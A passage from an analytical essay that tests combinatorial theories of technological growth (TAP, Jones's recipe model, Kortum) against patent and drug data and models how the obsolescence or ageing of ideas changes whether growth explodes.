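The fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Koppl and colleagues use the actual history of world population as L, and population rose more than fortyfold over the period, so the model has to explain only the rise in output per person, which they put at 11 to 17 times. If capital keeps pace with output, output per person in this equation rises with M^1.5, so the number of goods needs to grow only about five- to sevenfold in two thousand years. Starting from their 50 goods, that gives a few hundred today. The modern world has far more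 kinds of goods than that, so the M that fits world output must be a measure of productivity rather than a count of goods.

The economist Arthur Diamond makes a related objection in *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps* (2026). He points out that Henry Ford's assembly line raised output enormously by producing identical cars, and that the iPhone replaced a phone, a camera and a music player with one device. Neither advance in productivity depended on having more kinds of goods.

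Diamond also calls the exercise curve-fitting. Koppl and colleagues set P at about 0.0006 and exclude combinations of more than four goods, and he sees no evidence for either choice apart from the fit. With the printed constants and 50 initial goods, the number of goods explodes after about 60 periods, so the model can't describe two thousand years if a period is one year.

### Can the shape of a curve identify its cause?

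A curve that is flat and then steep could have many causes. Plain exponential growth has this shape on a linear scale. Something that grows by 1% a year for a thousand years makes half of its total gain in the last seventy. The growth rate of world output per person also rose, from almost nothing to an average of 1.6% a year between 1870 and 2008. But a single step up in the growth rate would produce nearly the same graph. Steel and colleagues mention this possibility and list mass production, international transport and computing as possible reasons for the step. They reply that these were products of recombination, which may be true, but we can't tell from the graph.

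Population growth is another possible explanation for the curve. More people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people. Steel and colleagues note that the curve keeps its shape when world output is divided by population, so it can't be explained only by more people producing more in total. But a larger population also includes more inventors, and because everyone can use an invention, output per person could rise too. Population and technology would then increase each other, and the number of possible combinations need not matter.

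*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) shows how flexible the combinatorial framework is. It fits world population with an equation in which pairs of people drive growth, and world output with one in which growth depends on output to the power 1.5. For lists of milestones in the history of life and civilisation, it uses all possible combinations. *Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) also applies TAP to molecules and living species, and takes the wide fit as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. The wide fit could equally mean that the framework can match almost any accelerating curve, in which case a good fit is weak evidence about how people invent things.

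The singularity dates predicted by fitting past data are no more reliable. Bellina and colleagues note that someone with population data up to the year 800 would have predicted a singularity about 300 years ahead, and someone in Napoleon's time would have predicted one about 30 years ahead.

Growth rates after the takeoff are a better test. They should keep rising if recombination is still driving an explosion, but a one-time change would leave them roughly constant. US productivity growth has fallen over the last century, which counts against a continuing explosion, at least in productivity.

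Diamond points out that China had more technology and more people than England in the year 1000, yet England industrialised first. North and South Korea started with the same technology in 1945 and have since diverged enormously. Koppl and colleagues attribute the time and place of the takeoff largely to accident, though they allow that seizure of property lowers P. But by Steel and colleagues' formula, the mean time to the explosion is inversely proportional to P. In the worked case, halving P delays the explosion from period 242 to period 483, or by about 2,400 years if a period were a decade. Even if the explosion is inevitable in the model, institutions could still determine whether it comes in this millennium or a later one, so the theory weakens rival explanations much less than Koppl and colleagues suggest.

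### Two centuries of patents

Patents let researchers study the combinations themselves. The US Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, and it reclassifies older patents when it introduces a code. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used these codes to study patents from 1790 to 2010, treating each code as a building block and each patent as a combination of these blocks.

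Combination is central to invention in this record, where 77% of patents have at least two codes. The share with only one code has fallen from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12%, which also fits the TAP prediction that inventions become more complex. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of new patents used a set of codes that no earlier patent had used.

Until about 1870, patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. After that, new codes arrived much more slowly, while patents and new combinations continued to grow together. Inventors evidently kept finding new combinations without many new building blocks. Possible combinations also far outnumbered the ones they used, and the gap kept widening.

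Weak feedback is a problem for the explosion theory. In TAP, every new item becomes a building block for the next round, but most new patents add no new code. Bellina and colleagues find that the number of patents has grown exponentially over time, while the number of codes grew roughly linearly until 1980. They can reproduce this with a model in which the number of patents rises exponentially with the number of codes. The model is combinatorial but has no explosion, because patents don't increase the supply of codes.

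Patent codes may miss some of the feedback, though. A patent covers a single invention made of closely related parts, so inventors can patent the components of a jet engine but not the engine itself, as Youn and colleagues explain. Once an engine exists, designers can use it as a part of an aircraft. If the codes don't record the engine as a new building block, they understate how much inventions build on one another.

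Inventors also choose their combinations much more selectively than TAP implies. About 40% of patents reuse an existing set of codes, which would almost never happen if people picked sets at random. *Long-run patterns in the discovery of the adjacent possible* (Taalbi, 2022) similarly finds that the links between Swedish products help predict which products come next. Selective search could make invention faster than the equation suggests, since people skip hopeless combinations. It also means that most of the subsets in the equation play no part in invention.

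The kind of combination has also changed over time. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow, meaning that all their codes came from the same broad class of technology. That share fell to about 30% after the Second World War and has climbed back to about 50% since 1970. A growing stock of ideas doesn't readily explain why broad combinations became more common and then less common. *Inventing modern invention* (2024) points to the industrial research lab, which produced a disproportionate share of radically new combinations. On that account, how people organised research mattered as well as how many ideas they had.

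*Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy, 2018) comes closest to measuring the feedback. Clancy estimates how many new patent applications each patent went on to induce, and finds that this number has trended downward since the 1940s. If recombination were accelerating, the number should rise as the stock of inventions grows, because each new invention has more partners to combine with. Clancy also finds that the connections patents make between technologies have become less and less novel since the 1950s. His estimates suggest that inventors can exhaust a field unless someone discovers new connections.

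This can be consistent with the steady 60% that Youn and colleagues found, because the two measures are different. A patent with five codes can have a new set of codes even if every pair in it is familiar, and exact repeats become less likely as patents have more codes. The share of new sets could therefore stay the same while the combinations became less original.

### New drugs from old parts

Recombination can be counted more cleanly in drugs, because chemists already describe molecules by their standard parts. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, studied 13,786 anti-allergic drugs, most of which never reached the market. He broke each one into functional groups, the small clusters of atoms that largely determine how a molecule behaves. A drug counts as novel if it contains a group that no earlier drug in the data had. It counts as a recombination if all its groups are known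 but the company has never combined them.

Between 1990 and 2010, recombinations rose from 68% of new drugs to 82%, and novel drugs fell from 20% to 8%. Recombination made up for the decline in novel drugs, but the number of newly patented drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year. The total number of drugs therefore grew linearly, even though the stock of known groups, and with it the number of possible combinations, kept rising.

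Twenty years of data on one class of drugs can't show what happens to technology as a whole. A field can level off while new fields open elsewhere, and a limit on research spending could also have kept the number of drugs flat. But Teng's comparison of companies gives some idea of how strongly the stock of parts affects further growth. A company that had used 1% more functional groups than another patented about 1.07% more drugs in the next five years. If the number of new drugs were proportional to the number of possible pairs, the figure would be about 2%. The same company adopted only 0.33% more groups that were new to it, so the larger its stock of parts already was, the smaller the percentage by which it grew. In the growth equation, 0.33 corresponds to z = −0.67, which means slower-than-exponential growth. Adjusting for company size changes the two figures to 0.88% and 0.47%, which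 lead to similar conclusions.

These are correlations across companies, and a company that knows more chemistry probably also has a bigger research budget. That would tend to exaggerate the effect of the stock, so the true feedback may be even weaker.

Drugs also differ in value, which a count doesn't measure. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with a novel group drew a stronger stock-market response when the company patented them, and later patents cited them more often. These more valuable drugs became rarer even though the total number of new drugs held steady.

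## The case that better combinations become too rare for an explosion

Jones assumes that people use only the best combination found so far, so capability depends on how productive that combination is rather than on the number of useful ideas. He treats each combination's productivity as a random draw from a probability distribution. A thousand new combinations then raise capability only if one of them beats the current best, which gets harder as the best improves. The number of combinations can therefore explode while capability grows at a steady rate.

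In this model, existing ideas are ingredients and their combinations are recipes. A recipe either includes a given ingredient or leaves it out, so N ingredients make 2^N recipes. Research means adding an ingredient and learning how good all the resulting recipes are. New recipes can become ingredients, which is why the smartphone could not be invented until the telephone and the semiconductor existed.

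### How rare the next improvement becomes

Suppose researchers have made K independent draws, and call the best of them Z. Let F̄(x) be the probability that a single draw is at least as good as x, so that F̄(Z) is the chance that the next draw beats the current best. Jones proves that as K grows,

K · F̄(Z) → ε

where ε is a random number with an average of 1, and the probability that it exceeds any value m is e^(−m). After a million draws, the next one has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being the new best. Luck makes the exact chance uncertain, but nine times out of ten it lies between 0.05 and 3 in a million.

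The proof starts from the probability that all K draws fall below x, which is (1 − F̄(x))^K. If we choose x so that F̄(x) equals m/K, this becomes (1 − m/K)^K, which approaches e^(−m) as K grows. As an intuitive example, if the climate is not changing, the latest of K days has a 1/K chance of being the hottest, because each day is equally likely to hold the record.

The result holds for any continuous distribution. But the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly outstanding draws become rare, determines how far the best draw has to rise for its chance of being beaten to fall to 1/K.

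### Three kinds of tail

With a Pareto tail, F̄(x) = x^(−β), so a draw twice as good is 2^β times rarer, however good the current best is. By the theorem, the best draw is then proportional to K^(1/β). If the number of draws, K, grows exponentially, the best draw also grows exponentially, at 1/β times the rate.

Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, used this argument to explain why American patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant over four decades while research employment increased sixfold (as described in Kortum (1997), *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*). In the model, inventors can patent an idea only if it beats every earlier idea for the same product. The tenth idea has a one-in-ten chance of doing so, and the hundredth a one-in-a-hundred chance. A thousand ideas yield about 7.5 patents on average and a million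 yield only about 14.4, so research has to grow exponentially to keep the flow of patents constant.

For that constant flow to produce steady percentage growth, each patent must bring the same average percentage improvement, however good the previous technique was. Kortum shows that only the Pareto distribution has this property. He notes that estimates of 1/β are generally below 0.1. If 1/β is 0.1, doubling all the research ever done would raise productivity by about 7%, and doubling productivity would take 1,024 times as much research.

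An exponential tail is thinner than a Pareto tail, in which draws become rarer by the same factor with each doubling of productivity. The probability that a draw exceeds productivity x is F̄(x) = e^(−θx), which falls by the same factor with each additional unit of productivity. The best of K draws is about (log K)/θ, so doubling the number of draws raises the best one by a fixed amount. If the number of draws grows exponentially, capability grows only linearly.

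The normal distribution, or bell curve, has an even thinner tail. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives figures for a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. When the best technology is at 0, half of new combinations beat it. At 1, about one in six does. Beating it takes more than 3 million tries at 5, and about 10^23 at 10.

In the last two cases, capability grows exponentially only if the number of draws grows much faster than exponentially, and the number of combinations can grow that fast. The table shows the level that a single draw has a 1 in 2^N chance of beating, which is roughly the level of the best of 2^N draws. For the exponential tail, θ is set so that raising the level by one point halves the chance of beating it. For the Pareto tail, β is 2.

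| Ingredients (N) | Recipes (2^N) | Normal tail | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.1 | 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1 million | 4.8 | 20 | 1,024 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 7.0 | 40 | 1 million |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 10.2 | 80 | 1.1 trillion |

With the exponential tail, the best draw rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, N, because each extra ingredient doubles the number of recipes and each doubling raises the best draw by one point. With the normal tail, the best draw rises roughly with the square root of N. If ingredients grow by 5% a year, capability grows by 5% a year with the exponential tail and about 2.5% with the normal tail. With a Pareto tail, combining ideas freely would lead to explosive growth, since capability would double with every two extra ingredients.

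### Capability follows the ingredients

Jones gets steady exponential growth because he assumes that ingredients grow exponentially. The next table shows what happens when that assumption changes. It starts with 100 ingredients, growing by 5% a year, and a capability of 100. The normal-tail rows use the square-root rule. In the super-exponential rows, ingredients grow in proportion to the square of their number (z = 1 in the growth equation).

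| Growth of ingredients | Tail | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exponential | 150 | 175 | 195 | 200 |
| Linear | Normal | 122 | 132 | 140 | 141 |
| Exponential | Exponential | 165 | 212 | 259 | 272 |
| Exponential | Normal | 128 | 146 | 161 | 165 |
| Super-exponential | Exponential | 200 | 400 | 2,000 | infinite |
| Super-exponential | Normal | 141 | 200 | 447 | infinite |

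The rarity of good recipes cancels the explosion in the number of recipes, but capability would still explode if recombination made the number of ingredients grow super-exponentially. If recipe quality has a normal tail, capability would explode on the same date as the number of ingredients.

A separate assumption about research prevents this in Jones's model. The number of new ingredients each year is α · R^λ · N^φ, where α is a constant, R is the number of researchers and λ allows for duplicated effort. The exponent φ is positive if past work makes new ingredients easier to evaluate and negative if it makes them harder to evaluate. Jones requires φ to be less than 1. With a fixed number of researchers, this is the growth equation with z = φ − 1, so z is always negative and growth is slower than exponential. Ingredients keep growing exponentially only because the population grows exponentially,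 and the number of researchers grows with it. If λ is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, ingredients eventually grow by 2% a year when φ is 0, by 4% when φ is ½, and by 1% when φ is −1.

So the model doesn't show that recombination can't cause an explosion. It shows that an astronomical number of combinations isn't enough to cause one.

The result also depends on the tail of the productivity distribution. If the logarithm of productivity follows a bell curve, instead of productivity itself, Jones finds that capability grows faster than exponentially even though ingredients grow at a constant rate. With a standard curve of this kind and ingredients growing at 5% a year, capability would grow by about 30% a year at 100 ingredients and 59% a year at 400. With a tail much thinner than the normal distribution's, such as that of the Gompertz distribution demographers use for human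 lifespans, the same growth in ingredients would give only linear growth in capability.

This is hard to apply to AI because capability has no natural unit. If performance follows a bell curve on one measure, the logarithm of that measure does not, so the same sequence of discoveries could look exponential on one scale and super-exponential on another. On a test with a maximum score, growth must eventually slow whatever we assume about recipes. If recipes' scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, each new ingredient would roughly halve the remaining gap to a perfect score.

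### Can anyone survey all the recipes?

In Jones's model, evaluating each ingredient takes the same research effort, even though the 21st ingredient adds about a million new recipes and the 41st about a trillion. In Weitzman's model, by contrast, testing each recipe uses resources. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* points out that if surveying recipes used real resources, growth in Jones's model would slow down, because resources grow exponentially at best and the number of recipes grows faster.

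The slowdown would be severe. With the same exponential tail, the best of a million tested recipes would score about 20 points. If the total number of tests then grew by 5% a year, the best score would take about 280 years to reach 40 points and another 550 or so to reach 80.

The essay also suggests that if the tail is fat, very productive discoveries might provide the resources to find more. But the tail would have to be extraordinarily fat for this to produce faster-than-exponential growth. If the tail is Pareto with exponent β and the number of tests that can be run is proportional to productivity, then the total number of tests so far, K, grows at a rate proportional to K^(1/β). That is faster than exponential only if β is below 1, which would make the mean of the distribution infinite. The estimates that Kortum cites imply a β above 10.

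Jones's main reply is that bad combinations may take almost no effort to reject. One of Jones's slides reads, "Maybe it is only the 'good' ideas that take time". For example, people can reject chicken ice cream without testing it in a laboratory, and chess grandmasters often find the best move even though the number of possible lines grows rapidly. Jones also quotes Poincaré's remark that useless combinations never reach the inventor's conscious mind. In *L’Invention Mathématique*, Poincaré guesses that the unconscious mind forms the combinations and that a sense of mathematical beauty lets only the promising ones through.

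Poincaré doubted that even the unconscious mind could form every combination, and he thought that if it formed only a few at random, it would probably miss the good ones. He tentatively suggested that conscious work beforehand sets certain ideas in motion, and that every new combination includes at least one of them. This narrows the search a great deal if ideas combine only in pairs. With 100 ideas, requiring each pair to include at least one of five chosen ideas cuts the number of pairs from 4,950 to 485. But it hardly helps if a combination can contain any number of ideas, because about 97% of all possible combinations include at least one of the five.

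This reply is also in tension with Jones's theorem, which assumes that draws are independent. If they are, you can't judge a recipe by how good a similar one is, so no amount of training could teach a mathematician which combinations to ignore. Training helps only if similar combinations tend to have similar value, and then 2^N recipes amount to fewer than 2^N independent draws. Jones leaves correlated draws for later work, but he expects the result to hold if the correlation fades quickly as recipes become less alike.

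Agrawal, McHale and Oettl take a position between assuming that surveying combinations uses no resources and assuming that it does. As the essay describes their model, researchers become less able to search through combinations as the number of combinations grows, so progress slows but never stops. *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* assumes that each test uses resources and lets a predictive model determine which to run first. Using predictions this way also requires similar combinations to have similar value.

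The size of recipes may be a bigger problem than the effort of surveying them. If every subset counts, a typical recipe uses about half of all the ingredients. Youn and colleagues report about 161,000 technology codes in the US patent system, so a typical recipe would combine some 80,000 of them. The patent on recombinant DNA, a landmark invention, has only 24. Patent codes undercount ingredients because they leave out parts that are not new, and Jones notes that the most advanced chip-making machines use components from 5,000 suppliers. But these are still very small fractions of everything available.

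Any fixed limit on recipe size removes the exponential growth. If only pairs count, 100 ingredients give 4,950 recipes and a best draw of about 12.3 points with the exponential tail, while 200 ingredients give 14.3 points and 400 give 16.3. Each doubling of the ingredients adds two points, so exponential growth in ingredients produces linear growth in capability. With recipes of exactly 24 ingredients, each doubling adds about 24 points, which is faster but still linear. Jones's result requires recipe size to grow roughly in proportion to the number of ingredients. He cites evidence that patents have been combining more technologies over time, but Youn and colleagues describe the increase as slow.

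### The flow of new ideas

Jones derives a testable difference between his model and Kortum's. If a patent is an idea that beats the previous best, the flow of patents is the number of new draws each year divided by the total number so far. In Kortum's model, draws grow exponentially and that ratio is constant. In Jones's model, with 2^N draws, each added ingredient yields about 0.69 patents per product on average, however many ingredients there already are, so patents grow as fast as the flow of ingredients. Steady growth requires more and more patents because thin tails make improvements small. With an exponential tail, a typical new best is better by a fixed number of points, which is a shrinking percentage.

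The US Patent Office granted about 40,000 patents to American inventors in each of the years 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 it was granting 186,000 a year to Americans and 390,000 in total. According to Jones, this rise would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth in Kortum's model, but no such increase has happened.

Changes in patent law since 1980 could account for part of the rise, so Jones looks at other measures. Between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge, patenting rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. The number of academic publications has grown by 3.3% to 4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database. Jones also uses Bryan Kelly and colleagues' count of breakthrough patents, which are those whose text differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones. That count rose more than twentyfold over about a century. Between 1950 and 2002 it grew by 3.9% a year, or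 2.0% without computers and electronics.

The evidence favours Jones over Kortum, but less clearly than the patent totals suggest. Breakthrough patents were fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, while the number of researchers grew quickly. Kortum reports no trend from 1952 to 1990 in the patents that France, Germany, Britain and the United States granted to their own residents. He mostly leaves out foreign patents because they come from research done elsewhere. Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they came from. Jones has the better argument about growth, but a country's foreign patents can also rise just because foreign companies have begun to file there.

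The growth in patent numbers also doesn't distinguish Jones's model from Weitzman's, in which the flow of new ideas rises exponentially once money is the limiting factor. It is evidence against the specific claim that a constant flow of large improvements drives growth.

A company with the best recipe can charge extra only to the extent that it is ahead of the second best. In Jones's model, improvements become so small that this lead shrinks towards zero in percentage terms. The reward for innovation would shrink too, and growth in an ordinary competitive market would decline. Real companies' profit margins and differences in productivity have not vanished, so Jones concludes that the model needs a new theory of both.

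### Replaced, but still available

In this model, every improvement makes the previous recipe obsolete, because people use only the best recipe for each purpose. This does not slow growth, because N never falls. The old recipe remains known and can still serve as an ingredient. Kortum likewise assumes that people can use a technique forever once someone discovers it.

Jones cites a finding by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. That supports the assumption that ingredients don't drop out, at least for technology as a whole, although the figure includes technologies that appear in very few new patents. Each ingredient appears in half of all possible recipes, so losing one would halve the number of usable recipes and cancel the gain from adding one.

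## What obsolescence does to the mathematics

Obsolescence slows invention only if people stop both using old ideas and combining them into new ones. Even then, recombination can end in an explosion if each idea has a fixed chance of becoming obsolete each year, but not if newer ideas push out older ones so that only a fixed number are usable at any time.

From here on, N is the number of ideas ever made and M is the number that people can still combine. The two are equal as long as no idea becomes obsolete.

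### Obsolescence by time

Suppose that new ideas come from pairs of usable ideas, and that each usable idea has a chance μ of dropping out in any period. Then

dM/dt = aM² − μM

With a = 0.0001 and μ = 0.01, a stock of 100 ideas gains one idea per period and loses one. The critical mass is therefore 100, or μ/a in general. Without obsolescence, the smooth equation for free recombination of pairs has no critical mass.

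Writing u for 1/M turns the equation into du/dt = μu − a, which is easy to solve. The result is

M(t) = 1 / [a/μ + (1/M₀ − a/μ) · e^(μt)]

where M₀ is the starting stock. If M₀ is above the critical mass, the bracket falls to zero and the stock becomes infinite at

t = (1/μ) · ln[M₀/(M₀ − μ/a)]

A stock of 110 ideas explodes after about 240 periods, compared with 91 periods if no ideas become obsolete. A stock of 90 shrinks to 77 after 100 periods and to 14 after 400. It produces about 140 new ideas over those 400 periods, but loses ideas faster than it produces them.

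Obsolescence delays the explosion for long only when the stock of ideas starts near the threshold. A stock of 101 takes 462 periods to explode, compared with 99 without obsolescence. A stock of 200 takes 69 instead of 50, and a stock of 1,000 takes 10.5 instead of 10. The delay shrinks because losses rise in proportion to the stock, while new ideas rise with its square. At 1,000 ideas, the stock gains 10% per period and loses 1%.

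Cortês and colleagues found the same pattern in the TAP equation, which lets any number of items combine. In one set of runs, they started with 2 items and gave every combination a 1% chance of success per period, which made the critical loss rate 0.5% per period. The explosion came after 85 periods without losses and after 94 with a loss rate of 0.1%. A rate of 0.49% delayed it to period 327, 0.499% to period 504 and 0.4999% to period 686. Each time the gap to the critical rate shrank tenfold, the explosion came only about 180 periods later. They conclude that the loss rate is not very crucial, because only a finely tuned value has a lasting effect. That is fair for a stock well above its critical mass, but in a small new field the loss rate can determine whether the explosion happens at all.

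Cortês and colleagues point out that when single items also yield modifications at a steady rate, only the difference between the modification rate and the loss rate matters. For example, a 2% modification rate with a 1% loss rate gives the same curve as a 1% modification rate with no losses.

Luck matters more once items can disappear. Steel and colleagues proved that in their random version of TAP, a stock that loses items always either explodes or dies out, and that the average time this takes is finite. They ran ten simulations starting from 10 items, with the same chances of success as in their worked case and a loss rate of 1% per period. Seven exploded and three died out.

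In those runs, losses exactly cancel the 1% gain from modifying single old items, so all net growth comes from combinations. With 10 items, combinations add only about one item every 200 periods, far too few to protect the stock from a run of bad luck. The rates of gain and loss imply a 49% chance of dying out from 10 items, so three extinctions in ten runs is slightly fewer than expected. The chance falls to 17% from 20 items, 4% from 30 and less than 0.1% from 50. Steel and colleagues write that the outcome could go either way until the stock reaches about 100 items, but it is practically settled well before that.

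The loss rate also matters a great deal at this size. Cutting it from 1% to 0.5% lowers the chance that a stock starting with 10 items dies out to below 0.1%, according to a bound given by Steel and colleagues. Raising it to 2% creates a critical mass of about 127 items, below which the stock shrinks on average. At 5%, the critical mass is about 268. In the pairs equation, by contrast, the critical mass rises in proportion to the loss rate.

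### When the feedback is weaker

Explosive growth continues even when ideas become obsolete over time, because the percentage rate of creation rises with the stock of ideas while the percentage rate of loss stays the same. When the stock has a weaker effect on creation, the same losses have quite different effects.

If z is 0 in the growth equation, people create new ideas at a constant percentage rate, and losses subtract from that rate. A stock that gains 5% a year and loses 1% grows by 4%. There is no critical mass, but the stock shrinks if losses exceed gains.

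If z is negative, the percentage rate of creation falls as the stock grows, eventually reaching the constant loss rate. Obsolescence therefore creates a ceiling rather than a threshold. With one new idea per period and a 1% loss rate, the stock settles at 100 wherever it starts. With z = −0.67, the value implied by Teng's comparison of drug companies, a stock of 100 with an initial creation rate of 5% a year and a loss rate of 1% levels off at about 1,100.

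More researchers can raise that ceiling. In Jones's model, z is negative but the number of researchers keeps growing. If φ is 0, λ is 1 and the number of researchers rises by 2% a year, losing 1% of ingredients a year leaves people with two-thirds as many ingredients as they would otherwise have, but the number of ingredients still grows by 2% a year in the long run.

### Obsolescence by displacement

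Steel and colleagues illustrate the loss of items with the car, which led to the decline of carriages, harness shops and buggies. This example fits their equation poorly, because the equation gives each item a fixed chance of disappearing each year. Carriages disappeared because something better arrived, and they might have lasted much longer otherwise.

Suppose people can combine only the newest 100 ideas. With a = 0.0001, the flow of new ideas is 0.0001 × 100², or one per period. Each new idea replaces the oldest usable one, so the flow stays at one per period and the total number of ideas ever made grows linearly.

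Obsolescence by time also balances at 100 usable ideas, with one arriving and one leaving per period. But if ten extra ideas arrive by chance, the stock of 110 is above its critical mass and eventually explodes. Under displacement, the same ten extra ideas would push out the ten oldest and change nothing else.

| Periods | Usable ideas: start at 90, lose 1% a period | Usable ideas: start at 110, lose 1% a period | Usable ideas: start at 110, no losses | Ideas ever made: start at 110, newest 100 usable |
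|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 50 | 85 | 118 | 244 | 160 |
| 90 | 79 | 129 | 11,000 | 200 |
| 200 | 55 | 305 | no value | 310 |
| 230 | 47 | 1,072 | no value | 340 |
| 400 | 14 | no value | no value | 510 |

A larger limit speeds up the flow of new ideas but doesn't change the kind of growth. If only the newest 1,000 ideas are usable, 100 new ones arrive per period and each stays usable for ten periods. Because new ideas displace old ones, the loss rate rises with the flow of new ideas. Steel and colleagues' proof allows the loss rate to change over time, but only if it stays below some fixed maximum. With displacement there is no such maximum, because a fast enough flow would make each idea's useful life arbitrarily short.

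A field can still speed up before it reaches the limit. With the same value of a and 10 starting ideas, combining only pairs brings the stock to 100 after 900 periods, following the curve that would become infinite at period 1,000. Growth is linear after period 900.

### Ideas that fade quickly

A sharp cut-off is a simplification, since people don't all abandon an idea at once. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) describes a model in which inventions gradually become less likely to enter new combinations as they age. In one version, called exponential ageing, an invention's weight is e^(−γn), where n is the number of newer inventions and γ sets how quickly the weight falls. With γ = 0.01, an invention loses about 1% of its weight with each new invention, and about half after 69 new inventions.

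Adding up the weights of all N inventions gives the effective number that people can combine:

M = (1 − e^(−γN))/γ

While N is much smaller than 1/γ, M is almost equal to N. As N grows, M approaches 1/γ and stops rising. If new inventions come from pairs, their flow is

dN/dt = aM² = (a/γ²) · (1 − e^(−γN))²

At first the flow of new ideas is close to aN², so growth is super-exponential. Later it is close to a/γ², a constant, so growth is linear. With a = 0.0001 and γ = 0.01, the flow levels off at one idea per period, as it does with a sharp cut-off at 100 ideas. The percentage growth rate rises from 0.09% per period at 10 ideas to a peak of 0.41% at about 126, then falls. Growth stops being super-exponential at that peak, when the flow is about half its eventual level.

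Solé and colleagues plot an example that starts with 5,000 inventions and sets γ at two in a million. Extrapolated, the early curve would reach a singularity at period 250. The exact solution instead gives about 144,000 inventions at that time, with about 12,500 more arriving per period. That rate keeps rising until it levels off at 200,000 per period. Solé and colleagues call the growing mass of forgotten inventions a "black hole" and put its edge where an invention has lost half of its weight. In this example, all but the newest 347,000 or so inventions eventually fall inside it.

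Combining more than two ideas at a time doesn't restore the explosion. If each invention combines k earlier ones, the flow levels off at a/γ^k. Even TAP, which allows combinations of every size, gives a constant flow if only the newest 100 items are usable. With the chances in the worked case, that flow is 1.7 new items per period.

Solé and colleagues also study a mixture in which some inventions modify a single earlier one and others combine two. Growth is exponential for about the first 50 periods, when modifications dominate, and then faster than exponential as pairs take over. With strong enough ageing, growth eventually becomes linear. In one of their settings, the rates level off at about 570 modifications and 1,250 pairs per period. Someone who saw the growth rate rising could easily mistake this for the start of explosive growth.

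Solé and colleagues describe exponential ageing as having a characteristic time scale, and conclude that it rules out singularities. But this result depends on their equations measuring an invention's age by the number of newer inventions, not by the years since it appeared. If weights instead fade at a rate μ per year, the effective stock follows the same equation as with obsolescence by time, dM/dt = aM² − μM, and reaches a singularity if it starts above the critical mass.

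### Ideas that fade slowly

Some old ideas stay useful for a very long time. In the other version that Solé and colleagues study, power-law ageing, an invention with n newer ones has a weight of n^(−γ). The effective number of usable inventions is then

M = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

for γ between 0 and 1. If each new invention combines k of them, the flow is proportional to M^k, and so to N^(k(1−γ)). In the growth equation, this means that

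1 + z = k(1 − γ)

A singularity requires z to be above 0, so k(1 − γ) must be above 1. When ideas combine in pairs, k is 2, so γ must be below 0.5. If γ is 0.25, z is 0.5 and growth still reaches a singularity, though it is less steep than with no ageing. If γ is 0.5, growth is exponential. If γ is 0.75, the number of inventions grows with the square of time, which is faster than linear but slower than exponential.

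Even in the borderline case, where γ is one half, old inventions lose much of their weight. An invention with 100 newer ones has a tenth of the weight it had when there was only one. A stock of 10,000 inventions counts as only 200, and a stock of a million as 2,000. The threshold for γ rises with the number of ideas in each combination, to two-thirds for triples and about 0.96 for combinations of 24, the number of technology codes in the patent on recombinant DNA.

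The formula fails when γ is 1 or more, because it gives infinite weight to the newest inventions. Counting inventions one at a time avoids this. With γ = 2, for example, the weights add up to less than 1.65 however many inventions there are, so growth is linear again.

The outcome in each of these cases depends on how fast the number of usable ideas grows as people produce more ideas. When ideas combine in pairs, growth explodes only if the number of usable ideas grows faster than the square root of the number ever made. A fixed limit of 100 usable ideas therefore prevents an explosion, but a fixed share of all ideas meets the condition even if the share is small. If only the newest tenth of all ideas is usable, there are a hundredth as many pairs, so the explosion still happens but takes 100 times as long.

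Jones cites a finding that more than 80% of all technologies ever developed still appear in new patents. This is hard to reconcile with a small fixed limit. But the finding counts a technology that appears once the same as one that appears constantly, so it fits either a large fixed share or a slow fade. It therefore can't show which side of the square-root line technology as a whole is on.

Bellina and colleagues describe ageing as a way to slow hyperbolic growth (the z = 1 kind) to exponential growth, so that a combinatorial model can match the patent record. In Solé and colleagues' equations, lasting exponential growth requires k(1 − γ) to be exactly 1. Any other value eventually leads to an explosion or to growth slower than exponential. Ageing alone is therefore unlikely to explain a long exponential trend, unless something keeps γ at the required value.

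### The patent curve that pointed to 2027

In the 2014 preprint of the article, *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, Solé and colleagues fitted the super-exponential equation, without ageing, to the total number of US patents. They fitted a curve for each of several possible singularity dates. The best fit forecast a singularity in 2027, with the number of patents proportional to (2027 − t)^(−0.87).

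This corresponds to z of about 1.14, which is outside the equation's allowed range of 0 to 1 and would mean that patents multiply even faster than pairs. The preprint is also inconsistent about the data. According to the text, the fit uses patents after 1980, but the graph's caption gives 1950 as the start. For the most recent period, 1 + z is 2 in the text but 1.5 in a caption. It was about 1 during the industrial revolution, when growth was exponential, and about 0.5 for most of the following century, when growth was slower than exponential. A singularity appears only if the fit is confined to recent decades, and choosing the stretch of data is "far from simple", according to the preprint's own footnote.

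Patents are numbered in sequence, so the numbers give a good approximation of the total issued. In FindLaw's *Issue Year and Patent Numbers Since 1836*, a reprint of the patent office's table, the total rises from 250,000 to 500,000 in about 12 years. The next three doublings take about 18, 24 and 42 years, the last ending in 1976. If growth had been super-exponential throughout, each doubling would have taken less time than the one before.

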